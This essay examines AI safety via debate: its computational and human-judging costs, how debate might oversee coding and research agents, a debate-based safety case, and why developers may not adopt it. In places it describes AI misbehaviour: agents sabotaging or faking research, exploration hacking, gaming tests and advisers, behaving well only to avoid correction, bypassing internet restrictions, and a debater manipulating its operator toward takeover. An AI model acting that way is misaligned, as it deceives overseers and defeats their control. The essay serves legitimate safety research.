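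The elapsed time depends on which action the system carries out in step 4, which the paper doesn't specify. If it carries out the winner's proposal, each verdict has to arrive before the next debate can begin, so human judges would need the full 33 hours for a single episode, no matter how many were hired. If the system always carries out Alice's proposal, as it would after training, the debates can be judged later, and 400 people could judge them all in five minutes. But the system would then sometimes carry out a bad action before anyone had considered Bob's objection, which is harmless in a simulation but could be dangerous with a real robot.

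### When the next action is hard to debate

Choosing an action can be treated as answering the question "What should be done next?" This helps only if a judge can tell from a short debate which of two actions is better, which is difficult for some kinds of work.

If a robot sends its motors 50 commands a second, its 400 actions would last eight seconds, and people would need 33 hours to judge them. Most of the debates would also be about trivial differences, such as whether the left knee should bend by 31 degrees or 32, on which a judge would have no opinion. The debaters could predict what would happen next, as they do in Go, until they reach a claim such as Bob's that Alice's robot will fall over within half a second. A good simulator could settle that claim, but it could also be used to train the robot without a debate.

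People can often judge a finished movement, such as a simulated backflip. Debate therefore isn't much use for fast movement, but other methods already work for it. Debaters could argue about larger actions, such as picking up a cup, but a robot would need another system to turn the chosen action into movements.

Some actions are hard to judge because their value shows only much later. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result. Debate has an advantage here because it gives the system a verdict on each action. In a task of 400 actions, a system that learns only from the final result gets a single signal for all of them.

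Those verdicts are only as good as the judge's ability to predict what an action will lead to. The benefit of a move in Go may not appear until a hundred moves later, but debaters can play that far ahead because the rules fix what every move does. Debaters arguing over whether a company should spend two years on a new product can offer only forecasts. If judges tend to favour quick, visible gains, training will reward the system for choosing actions that produce them. Each game ends with the verdict, so the action's eventual result doesn't affect the reward.

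Hubinger sees a similar weakness in approval-based amplification, in which a person, helped by a model, approves or disapproves of each action. He expects recursive reward modelling to do better at long-term strategies that approval of single actions wouldn't encourage. Holding a separate debate about each action has the same short horizon. However, he thinks a short horizon can improve safety, since a model that cares about long-term results has more reason to deceive its developers. Extending debate's horizon to make it more competitive might therefore make it less safe.

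Chance causes a more fundamental problem, which affects ordinary decisions because the best action usually depends on a forecast of uncertain events. Repeatedly halving a simulation can narrow a disagreement about it to a single step, but Irving and colleagues concede that this simple protocol fails when the steps are random, because Alice can choose the random events to suit her.

Suppose a factory's managers ask whether to order spare parts. Each week's delivery has a 10% chance of being late, independently of the others. Alice says they don't need spares, and describes a year in which all 52 deliveries arrive on time. Each week of her story is plausible, because it has a 90% chance of happening, but the probability of the whole year is 0.9<sup>52</sup>, or about 0.4%. Bob can't find a week that looks wrong, however he divides the year.

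In this case, Bob can easily reply by counting the late deliveries and pointing out that a typical year should have about five, while Alice's year has none. Irving and colleagues suggest looking for a measure of this kind, but they doubt that one always exists. Bob could also describe another plausible year, in which a late delivery stops production for a week, to show that a single story can't settle the question. But a dishonest debater could make the same reply to a perfectly typical story.

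For a simple model of weekly deliveries, fixing the random numbers in advance might also work well. In 2018, Irving and colleagues doubted that this would work in general and left finding a natural protocol as an open problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later dealt with one kind of randomness, the variation in people's verdicts, by having a debater state probabilities.

The managers actually need an average over many possible years. If Alice and Bob disagree about the average of a million simulated years, they need about 20 halvings to reach a single year and another six to reach a single week. The judge also needs an understandable way to identify each group of years, and the debaters have to calculate an average for each group. This is manageable for one important decision, but a task with 400 such actions would require more than 10,000 halvings in every training episode.

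## How debate could guide a system that acts

A developer could hold a separate debate about every action a system takes, or hold debates only about a whole plan, a finished piece of work or a few risky steps. The developer could also use debate to train an adviser for another system to consult.

For years, it was unclear how debate's supporters meant it to be used. Debates might generate training data, produce solutions in a working system, or check another model's answers. In 2024, a participant in an online forum on AI alignment asked supporters which use they intended and what problem they wanted debate to solve. The questioner complained that most papers explored the properties of debates without explaining where debate fits into building an AI system. The exception was the paper on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where people judge debates only during training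 and the models keep debating without them afterwards.

One person replied that debate could serve all of these purposes. On this view, debate is a way to evaluate plans, actions or answers that a person couldn't evaluate alone in a reasonable time, and developers can decide separately how to use the verdicts. If the finished system has to run on little compute, they can distil the verdicts into a reward model and train the system with it. If they have enough compute to run debates while the system is in use, they can avoid the losses from distillation. The questioner answered that this flexibility makes debate hard to criticise, because an objection to one use may not apply to another.

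A single task shows how much the uses differ. Suppose an online shop's orders fail when the bank doesn't respond to a charge, and the shop asks a coding agent to make the payment system try again. The bank may have taken the money before the connection failed, in which case a second attempt would charge the customer twice. One remedy is to send the same reference number with every attempt, so the bank can recognise a repeat. The agent has to read the code, edit several files, run tests and release the change, which takes 400 actions.

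### Debating the plan

The debaters could argue about the plan before the agent changes any code. Alice proposes that the system retry a failed charge up to three times. Bob objects that a customer could be charged four times, and proposes using a reference number. The judge can settle this by reading one paragraph of the bank's documentation.

This takes few resources because one debate covers all 400 actions. The developer can either limit these debates to training and let the model plan alone afterwards, or hold a new debate each time someone gives the agent a task.

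Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that problems of this kind are arguably the most important for safety. In these problems, a model proposes a plan, then argues step by step that the plan will have the desired result. For the payment system, that argument would depend on facts the debaters may not know, such as whether any other program also charges customers' cards.

Even a good plan can lead to a bad change. The agent might misread it and write code that creates a new reference number for each attempt. It might also discover halfway through that subscriptions go through an older program that can't send reference numbers. The plan doesn't cover this, so the agent has to improvise or ask for another debate.

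Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Debate*, tested a version of this approach on software repairs. Their system works in four steps:

1. It maps how the parts of a program depend on each other and traces up to 20 paths along which the fault could have spread.
2. It selects six varied paths, and several copies of a language model vote on which is the most promising.
3. Five copies each write a repair plan, criticise the others' plans and revise their own.
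4. Another copy combines the results into one plan, and an agent uses it as the starting point for editing the program.

They tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The table shows how many the full system solved and how many it solved with one part removed at a time. All the results use the same language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324.

| System | Problems solved |
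|---|---|
| Complete system | 41.4% |
| Without the debate | 37.2% |
| Without the repair plan | 35.4% |
| Without several possible fault paths | 31.4% |
| Best other agents tested with this model | 38.8% |

The debate accounted for 21 of the 207 problems solved, compared with 50 for considering several possible fault paths. The experiment suggests that arguing over a plan can help an agent that then has to take many actions, but it is weak evidence about debate as a safety method. Nobody trained the models to debate, and the copy that combined the plans was no weaker than the others. The copies also tried to agree on one plan instead of competing to win, as they would in a zero-sum debate.

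### Judging the finished work

A developer could also let the agent finish the task in a test copy of the payment system and then hold a debate about what it did. Bob searches the new code and the record of the agent's actions. He points to the line that creates a new reference number for each attempt, and the judge checks that line. The verdict becomes the reward for the whole sequence of actions.

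This takes one verdict per training episode instead of 400, and nobody has to judge anything after training. Bob also has an easier job than in a debate about a plan, because he can point to what the agent has already done. Kenton and colleagues say developers might need debate for material such as long records of coding agents' work, though they tested debate only on mathematics.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark's tests may not cover everything a change can affect. In one example, an agent's repair passed the tests but failed to raise an error message in a case where the correct repair did. Similarly, the shop's tests might never simulate a bank that takes the money and then fails to respond.

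Debate can help find such gaps. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the written description of the task. The researchers used these cases to produce a corrected version of the benchmark. They see tests, judges and critics as complementary.

A single verdict for 400 actions brings back the problem of credit assignment. It may also reward bad conduct if the judge looks only at the result. For example, the agent might copy customers' card details into an unprotected file while looking for a bug, then deliver a good program. Bob would need to be able to object to how the agent worked as well as to what it produced.

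So far, the evidence that debate improves judgements of code comes mostly from short, self-contained problems, and the results vary. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than one-sided consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. Simply showing the judge the answers worked at least as well as either method.

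The later experiment by Elasky and colleagues was more encouraging. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy. Approving wrong solutions is particularly harmful in training because it rewards the agent for faulty work. Elasky and colleagues left tasks with several turns to future work.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the effects of optimizing a model more strongly for the judge's approval. For each of 28 programming, logic and mathematical proof problems, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and up to 20 replies to each criticism. They then selected the solutions that scored best with a weaker judge. This method imitates some effects of training without changing the model, but it still cost about $500 per problem.

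On the programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and letting the model reply to the critic raised accuracy further. On the proofs, however, replies made the results worse. Selecting the most damaging criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference, so a fixed critic may sometimes be enough. But in the early tests by Kenton and colleagues, a ready-made critic didn't help. Arcadia's method couldn't show how a model's behaviour would develop over a long training run, which may explain the difference.

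It is also uncertain how well people who can't program could judge this sort of work. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot studies in which people without programming experience had to decide which of two results a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project mainly because language models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

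### Turning verdicts into a reward model

The reward predictor in the 2018 proposal still needs a debate as input. A developer could go further and train a reward model to predict, without a debate being held, how a debate about an action would end. After training on, say, 10,000 debates about other programs, this model could score millions of a coding agent's actions. It might learn to give a low score to any code that repeats a charge without a reference number.

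Most of the work then comes at the beginning, and each further score takes very little. But nobody is looking for flaws in the particular program any more. If the reward model has learned to check for a reference number, the agent may learn to put one where the bank ignores it, a flaw Bob might have noticed.

Kenton and colleagues expect debate to remain effective better than some other remedies as models become more capable, because the model in training also supplies the criticism. A reward model that stays the same while the agent improves lacks this advantage. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows how a fixed judge can fail. The study used language models, without any debate, to judge many coding agents' attempts at the SWE-bench Verified problems. The judges could be very accurate on successful repairs and still accept many failed ones.

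The judges were also more likely to accept a failed repair if it came from a stronger agent. The average correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed repairs was 0.82, and this wasn't just because different agents attempted or failed different problems. The judges did worst on the problems where help would be most valuable. They were 38 to 48 percentage points more likely to accept a failed repair when no other agent had solved the problem than when all the others had.

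A developer could keep holding debates about the agent's latest work and retraining the reward model, but this would add to the cost. How often it is necessary depends on the task. In the 2024 discussion, one commenter argued that developers can always distil debate into a model if they care only about average performance. Average performance isn't enough for a payment system, where a fault affecting one order in 10,000 may matter a great deal. The reward model may also have seen very few examples of such a fault.

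### Consulting an adviser

The shop could keep its existing agent and give it an adviser trained by debate. Before writing the new code, the agent asks whether it is safe to retry a charge when the bank hasn't responded. The adviser replies that it is safe only if every attempt carries the same reference number. The debates took place during training, so each consultation takes no more computation than an ordinary answer. One adviser could also serve many different agents.

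However, the adviser's answer helps only if the agent asks the right question. If the question doesn't mention the older subscription program, the answer may be correct in general but wrong for this shop. The agent may also not realize that it needs to ask.

The agent may also ignore the advice. If its training rewarded it for finishing quickly, it may have learned to skip the consultation or to rephrase its question until it gets permission. The shop could block every release that the adviser hasn't approved, but if the agent then learns from which releases get through, it can learn to exploit the adviser's mistakes, as it could with any fixed judge. Having a programmer read the advice and make the change avoids this problem, but the shop then loses much of the speed it wanted from an agent.

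### Debating the risky actions as they come up

Most of the agent's 400 actions involve reading files or running tests and do no lasting harm if they are mistakes, but releasing a faulty change to customers could. The shop could let the agent work freely but hold a debate before any action that affects the live payment system. With five such actions at five minutes each, a person would spend 25 minutes judging, compared with 33 hours for all 400. Unlike judging during training, this work recurs with every new task, and the agent has to wait for each verdict.

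Someone has to decide which actions to debate. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes debate as a method of overseeing a system, and studies the separate question of when to oversee it. In the payment example, a rule to debate actions that affect the live system might miss an edit to a shared file that another program later copies into that system.

Small mistakes can also accumulate between debates. If each of the other 395 actions has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that all are right is about 67%. At 99% each, it falls to about 2%. Many mistakes will be harmless or show up in tests, but Bob needs to see the whole change before its release, because a debate about the release command alone would not reveal what the agent was releasing.

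If the agent works at night or handles thousands of tasks, the shop will probably want a model as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some reason for caution. The best method for combining several people's verdicts raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of weaker language models, even with more judges. Having people judge may therefore be worth the delay when an action is risky, though 65.3% would be too low for a decision about customers' money.

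### A safety case for a research agent

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these approaches. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is only a sketch because much of the evidence it would need doesn't exist yet. All four researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

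The system in the example is slightly better than people at AI research, and an AI company uses two copies of it internally. One copy, the oracle, discusses research ideas with developers but can't run code. The other is an agent that carries out research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

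The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. More precisely, the debaters have come close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by behaving in any other way.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. When the company uses the agent, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
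4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The second claim needs an indirect defence, since nobody can check all the answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous procedure that goes through every possible argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge at the end of each line of argument. They would have to show that this procedure nearly always reaches the truth, and that a short debate gives nearly the same results. The short debate they have in mind is prover-estimator debate.

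### Why the training continues

The third claim depends on continuing to train the agent after the company starts using it. Each of the agent's actions is the subject of a debate on a question such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" The company regularly uses the verdicts to update the agent.

Continuing to train an agent while it is in use deals with two weaknesses of training that stops. The agent may meet situations that its training didn't cover, or it may behave well during training and change its behaviour afterwards. If training continues, the agent faces the same incentives throughout, and the company can correct mistakes that the debates reveal. A model that imitates human judges would decide these debates, so people wouldn't have to judge every action. But the company would have to pay for the computation for as long as it used the agent.

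The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which the company trains another version of the model to debate whether the paper contains untrue claims. The company uses the paper only if it passes all of several debates. If a paper with untrue claims had a 10% chance of passing one debate, it would have only a 0.1% chance of passing three independent ones. The real chance could be much higher, because a judge that misses a flaw in one debate may well miss it in the others.

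### Why single mistakes must be cheap

Updating the agent after a mistake doesn't undo the mistake. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, and *k* is the number of decisions between updates, then ρ*k* must be small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose a wrong decision by the payment agent could cost at most $50, the price of refunding one customer, and the company updates the agent after every 1,000 decisions. The company could then lose at most $50,000 before the next update. But if one bad command could reveal every customer's card details, ρ would be enormous, and even very frequent updates wouldn't make the setting low-stakes.

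Buhl and colleagues suggest that a full version of the argument could limit the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned agent, over *T* decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit would be

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

The first part covers mistakes the agent makes before training corrects them. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision falls over time. The second part covers mistakes that debate fails to catch, and it grows at a constant rate. With ρ at $50 and an error rate of 0.1%, this second part averages five cents per decision.

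The argument for the research agent depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them are bad, the company should expect about ten. The argument works only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten, even if the agent chose its bad actions as cleverly as possible. Resetting the data centre should stop errors from building up from one run to the next. This could fail if the agent interfered with the reset, or if separate copies coordinated without communicating because they reason in the same way.

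### What remains unproved

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques. One large gap concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might keep a strong counterargument hidden from people by never using it. Training would then appear complete even though the debaters were far from their best play.

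One possible test is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't protecting a weak position. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas, but they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

In a much easier test, Kenton and colleagues instructed their mathematics model to give wrong answers. Training by debate soon overcame this, and the model became about as accurate as when it was trained without the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned a harmful goal, and was trying to protect it, might be much harder to change.

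The simulated judge may also copy people's systematic mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, even though they exclude questions about values. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, which protects against debaters who shift the meaning of a word, though Buhl and colleagues hope later methods can combine the two.

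Even if the agent always gave true answers, its actions might not be good. A paper can contain only true statements and still mislead its readers by leaving things out. Debates about the agent's individual actions might catch some of this, but choices that each look reasonable could still do harm together. Buhl and colleagues list the connection between honest answers and aligned actions as an open problem.

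They also suggest extending the argument to settings where a single mistake could do serious damage. The agent would propose many possible actions, and debates would filter out the bad ones before it acted. The payment agent might suggest ten ways to release its change and use one that survived Bob's objections. They think this could help keep the error rate down without relying on later corrections, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the remaining errors were harmless.

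## Whether the extra cost would keep developers from using debate

Developers might avoid debate even if they could afford it, because their competitors wouldn't have to pay for it. The argument has four steps:

1. Training by debate costs more than another method, or produces a less capable system for the same money.
2. Developers compete for customers and investors, and sometimes for a strategic advantage.
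3. A developer that spends more or offers a weaker system loses ground to developers that don't.
4. Developers will therefore choose the other method.

Irving and colleagues accepted this reasoning in 2018, but replied that most of the benefits would survive an acceptable delay.

Society may benefit from waiting for debate even when an individual developer does not. Suppose debate would delay a drug-designing model by a year. Society would keep most of the new drugs' value, because it would have them for decades afterwards. But if one company waits and another doesn't, the first may lose its customers, and patients will take drugs designed by the less trustworthy model anyway. The long-term benefit is a good reason for all developers to wait together, under a law or an agreement, but it gives a single company little reason to go first.

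The argument also assumes that the cheaper method can do the same job. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) gives the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. He says the model is "pretty useless" if it is unreliable and nobody knows why it gives the answers it does. If debate were the only way to get reliable answers, a developer who skipped it would have less to sell. The argument is stronger for products whose customers can't tell, or don't mind, that some of the answers are wrong.

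### Can debate be safe without being competitive?

The July 2020 exchange in *The “AI Debate” Debate* was about whether researchers need to worry about competitiveness in advance. Michael Cohen, an alignment researcher, wrote the post, and Christiano apparently wrote the main reply.

Cohen's main fear was that a debater would trick its operator into running code that took over the world and settled the debate in its favour. As a precaution, he considered limiting the debaters' horizon, meaning how many of the operator's future messages they try to influence. Developers would start with a very short horizon and lengthen it until the system began to do useful work. He preferred to put the judge in a sealed room and end the debate when the judge left, so that any code the judge ran afterwards would come too late to affect the result.

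Cohen saw little need to settle other questions first if debate was safe to run. For example, judges might be unable to follow arguments far above their level, but this wouldn't be a catastrophe. Researchers could "try it out and tinker" with the rules until debate worked, or give up. The same reasoning applies to cost, since a developer could run debate on a small scale and stop if it was too expensive.

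Safety precautions can make a system less competitive. Cohen agreed with a commenter that a chatbot would be useless if it could print only one word at a time and its objective extended only to the operator's next input. Limiting this horizon therefore helps only if debate becomes useful at a shorter horizon than the one at which it becomes dangerous.

Christiano disagreed with both the conclusion and the way Cohen separated safety from usefulness. He argued that researchers were still working out which approaches to alignment were plausible, so viability mattered as much as safety. He also thought debate was unlikely to be safe unless it was roughly competitive, because people need its honest answers to keep malicious systems in check. For example, if a malicious system hides a weakness in a bank's software and the bank's honest adviser isn't capable enough to find it, the bank's staff are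 no better off than if they had tried to supervise the malicious system by themselves.

Christiano thought this would be true even if only one AI project existed. A model might behave well in training only to avoid correction, and its overseer would have to be capable enough to notice. Debate uses aligned models to guide the training of others. If the aligned models couldn't keep up with the model in training, he expected enough training to produce a model that killed its operators.

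Cohen replied that an overseer can match the model it supervises without matching other companies' systems. This matters for debate because self-play produces evenly matched debaters at any level of ability, so a developer could have them and still be a year behind its competitors. Cohen's reply covers a malicious model inside the developer's laboratory, but not a stronger one built by somebody else.

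### How large a lead, and how fast the progress

Cohen and Christiano also had different expectations about the leading projects. Cohen thought it fairly likely that the next project after DeepMind, OpenAI, the United States and China would be far behind the best of them. He expected a period of "at least a few months, and maybe more than a year" in which one or two teams had AI powerful enough to kill everyone and nobody else had AI more valuable than a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. During that time, a leading team could try debate without much danger from others.

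The reply was that many people would have systems far more valuable than such a worker long before anyone had AI that dangerous. Cohen then lowered his confidence. He said he should have written "better at killing" instead of "valuable", and suggested separate research plans for the two possibilities.

Christiano granted that safety without competitiveness could matter if a project had a very large lead or progress was very rapid. Otherwise, he argued, someone whose own AI could easily kill them would probably already have been in danger from other people's AI. Cohen still thought a team might be able to control a dangerous system in its own laboratory before the team could defend itself against a similar system elsewhere. With a large enough lead, the team would have time to learn how to defend itself.

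Faster AI progress makes a delay more harmful to a developer, but it also makes a lead more valuable. Suppose debate puts a developer eight months behind where it would otherwise be. If the length of task the best systems can complete doubles every two years, the delay would reduce the length of task the developer's system can complete by about 20%. If the length doubles every four months, the reduction would be 75%. But a developer that started with an eight-month lead over its competitors would end up level with them in either case.

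A lead over competitors doesn't help a company that needs honest answers to supervise its own most capable model, because the company would still need a debate-trained system good enough to understand that model.

Later events support the reply to Cohen's original wording, because by 2026 several companies had systems that did valuable work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that developers train modern systems for autonomous software engineering, original mathematical research and tasks in a wide range of occupations. This doesn't settle the claim Cohen said he had meant to make, because a system can be valuable without being able to deceive its operator and do serious harm.

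His advice to experiment has worked well so far. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic without a word limit and found that it needed one. But they were working with mathematics problems, where they had the correct answers and a failed debate did no harm. A developer who tried debate on more dangerous work might not discover a failure so easily.

### What training from human feedback cost

Developers have already adopted one alignment method that relies on human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the method took very little computation compared with training GPT-3 itself.

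The table gives the figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day. The last two rows are illustrative and based on the assumption that debate increases the computation for reinforcement learning in proportion to the amount of text the models write.

| Training | Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's training |
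|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| InstructGPT, learning from written examples | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback | 60 | 1.6% |
| Debate with one answer and one objection | 120 | 3.3% |
| Debate with two answers and six statements | 480 | 13% |

With these assumptions, even the longer debates would use only about 11% more total computation than ordinary human feedback. That is close to the 10% overhead that a commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested as a target for amplification.

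The increase would be much larger for a developer that did more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took as much computation as the original training, the short debates would raise the total by half, and the long ones would make it four and a half times as large. A small increase in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that debate would add little computation to the training of later systems.

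OpenAI also saved money on human judgement when it trained InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, but for most comparisons it paid only one of them to choose the better answer, even though contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives cost as the reason. If judges had to read a debate before every choice, a developer would have an even stronger reason to pay for fewer judgements.

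The paper makes a version of the adoption argument: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." OpenAI considered the tax low for human feedback, but that was only part of the method's appeal, because human feedback also made the models more helpful. At the time, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

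InstructGPT shows that developers will pay for alignment when it also improves the product, but not that they would pay for safety alone. Developers could have the same motive to use debate if it improved answers that customers cared about. The paper also describes human feedback as a building block of several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, including debate. A developer that already collects human judgments has paid for some of what it would need to use debate.

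### Who stopped working on debate, and who resumed

OpenAI's work on debate seems to have wound down after December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano reported that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. Barnes was still at OpenAI when Filan interviewed her about debate in April 2021. By the time Filan interviewed Christiano that December, all three of debate's inventors had left OpenAI, where they had proposed it. Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center, Amodei had co-founded Anthropic, and Irving had joined DeepMind.

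Interest in debate continued, although from outside it could look as if it had ended. In the 2024 forum discussion about debate's purpose, one participant had the impression that serious work had stopped a few years earlier, but withdrew the remark after someone pointed to two papers from 2022 and further work from November 2023. Another participant said that most of the original researchers had stopped, but new people had started and Irving had either continued or returned.

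Much of the work in 2022 was preparatory. On Filan's podcast, AXRP (2022), Irving discussed how to get language models to debate usefully. Meanwhile, researchers tested debate with people writing the arguments. The results, including those in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), weren't encouraging.

By December 2023, the work at Anthropic and New York University had produced better results. The researchers hired members of the university's debate team to argue about short stories and judge each other's debates. The judges couldn't read the whole story, but they eventually chose the right answer about 84% of the time. They did about 10 percentage points better than when they questioned a single adviser who had to defend an assigned answer.

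Debate transcripts were also only 68% as long as those with a single adviser, because judges who had no second debater to point out problems had to ask many more questions. So debate can save some of the judge's time compared with another form of human questioning. But the whole study took several hours a week from each participant over several months, and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

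Researchers at Anthropic had also begun to train versions of Claude 2, the company's language model, to debate. Each debater wrote one long argument, and another version of Claude 2 was the judge. Training improved the judge's accuracy, and the debaters gained about 100 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With that gain, they would be expected to win about 64% of debates against the untrained version. Bowman called the work unfinished and said that absolute accuracy was still "not great."

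Google DeepMind also took up debate. Its researchers published the theory of doubly-efficient debate in 2023 and were training models for the mathematics experiment by 2026. Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he worked on the 2025 safety case with Buhl and colleagues. The Australian government has since supported research on debate too. Its AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources helped pay for it.

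Public money can lower the cost of developing rules for debate. If government researchers find and publish a better set, a company doesn't have to invent its own. The company would still have to pay for the judges and the computation whenever it trained a model.

As of October 2026, no AI developer is known to have reported using debate to train a released product. A company might use it without disclosing that, but the published work still looks like research on a method that isn't ready. As future work, Kenton and colleagues list scaling up the training, making the judge harder to exploit and extending debate to tasks without automatic checks.

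### Cost and the other explanations

Developers haven't adopted debate, but this doesn't confirm the adoption argument, because for most of this period they had other reasons not to use it. One is that language models were too weak to debate well. OpenAI couldn't have built a working debate product in 2020 at any cost. Bowman said in his 2023 talk that even nine months earlier, the best models could only just begin to debate the short stories, which is why the researchers started with human debaters. He also wanted to try much harder questions in chemistry, biology and physics, but found that "current language models aren't good enough." GPT-4 answered only 39% of them correctly, even with a search tool.

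Obfuscated arguments were another obstacle. Barnes and Christiano had run into them with human debaters and judges, before anyone had to pay to train a model on the debates. They thought amplification, the method most closely related to debate, might have the same limitation, so switching to it might not avoid the problem. Prover-estimator debate now addresses the problem, but only in theory.

It is also unclear what a developer would get for the money. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that earlier theory mainly concerns which answers a pair of debaters could prove to a judge. A developer also needs a training process that teaches a model to find those answers, and a way to check that it has learned to. The paper argues that learning should therefore be central to research on supervising systems more capable than people.

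Some safety researchers have doubts that would remain even if debate were free. One critic wrote in an online discussion that debate didn't seem to address scheming, in which a model hides harmful goals from its developers. The critic also knew of no research likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically. A developer that shared these doubts might spend its safety budget on something else.

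Work on debate picked up in 2023, once language models were good enough to debate. If competition had been the main reason for neglecting debate, interest should have fallen as the AI industry became more competitive. The timing is therefore some further evidence that weak models explain the gap better than cost does. This evidence is limited because better models also made debate cheaper by making it possible to replace human judges. Companies could also support the research and still refuse to adopt the result, since a small research project costs far less than using debate to train every new product.

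Cost and reliability are hard to separate as reasons for not using debate. A developer can save money by using a weaker language model as the judge instead of a human, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate sometimes made such models significantly more accurate and sometimes made them less accurate. A developer who rejects debate because the cheaper version doesn't work might use the version with human judges if it cost less.

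Offering developers a form of debate that worked reliably on tasks without an answer key would be a better test of the adoption argument, but nobody has done this yet. If developers then continued to use a cheaper and less reliable method, cost would be a much more convincing explanation for their not using debate.

### What might persuade a developer to pay

Developers would be more likely to adopt debate if it fixed faults that their customers noticed. One fault it might fix is the tendency of coding systems to cheat. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains that if a training environment for software engineering is even slightly misconfigured, a system will often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, instead of solving the problem. A company that sells coding agents has a commercial reason to prevent this, whatever it thinks about the long-term risks of AI.

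A developer may have cheaper ways than debate to make its product more reliable, such as repairing the training environment. One commenter on prover-estimator debate expected language models to remain useful on loosely defined questions after training on tasks that a computer can check. On this view, a developer will have a fairly good product without debate, so debate's practical value depends on how much it costs to make that product more reliable.

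Suppose a coding agent completes a million tasks a year and makes a hidden mistake in 2% of them, and that each mistake costs the customer $100. The mistakes cost customers $2 million a year. If debate halved the number of mistakes, customers should be willing to pay up to $1 million a year for it. But they would pay much less if they didn't know about the mistakes or if the harm fell on other people, and in those cases customer demand would also give the developer little reason to make its system safer.

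A company might value reliability more in a system it uses itself than in one it sells. If an AI research agent sabotaged the company's own experiments, the company would bear much of the loss. So it might pay for debate to supervise that agent while selling products trained in cheaper ways. Competition would still matter, since expensive supervision could slow the company's research.

Events in 2026 suggest that developers will accept some delays for safety but are reluctant to commit to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses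 internet curbs*). Anthropic, however, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor (2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The decision would therefore depend on the size of the lead, much as it did in Cohen's argument. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can accept a delay even in a competitive market, but they followed incidents involving its own agents. To use debate, a developer would have to accept the extra cost before anything had gone wrong, and again for each new model.
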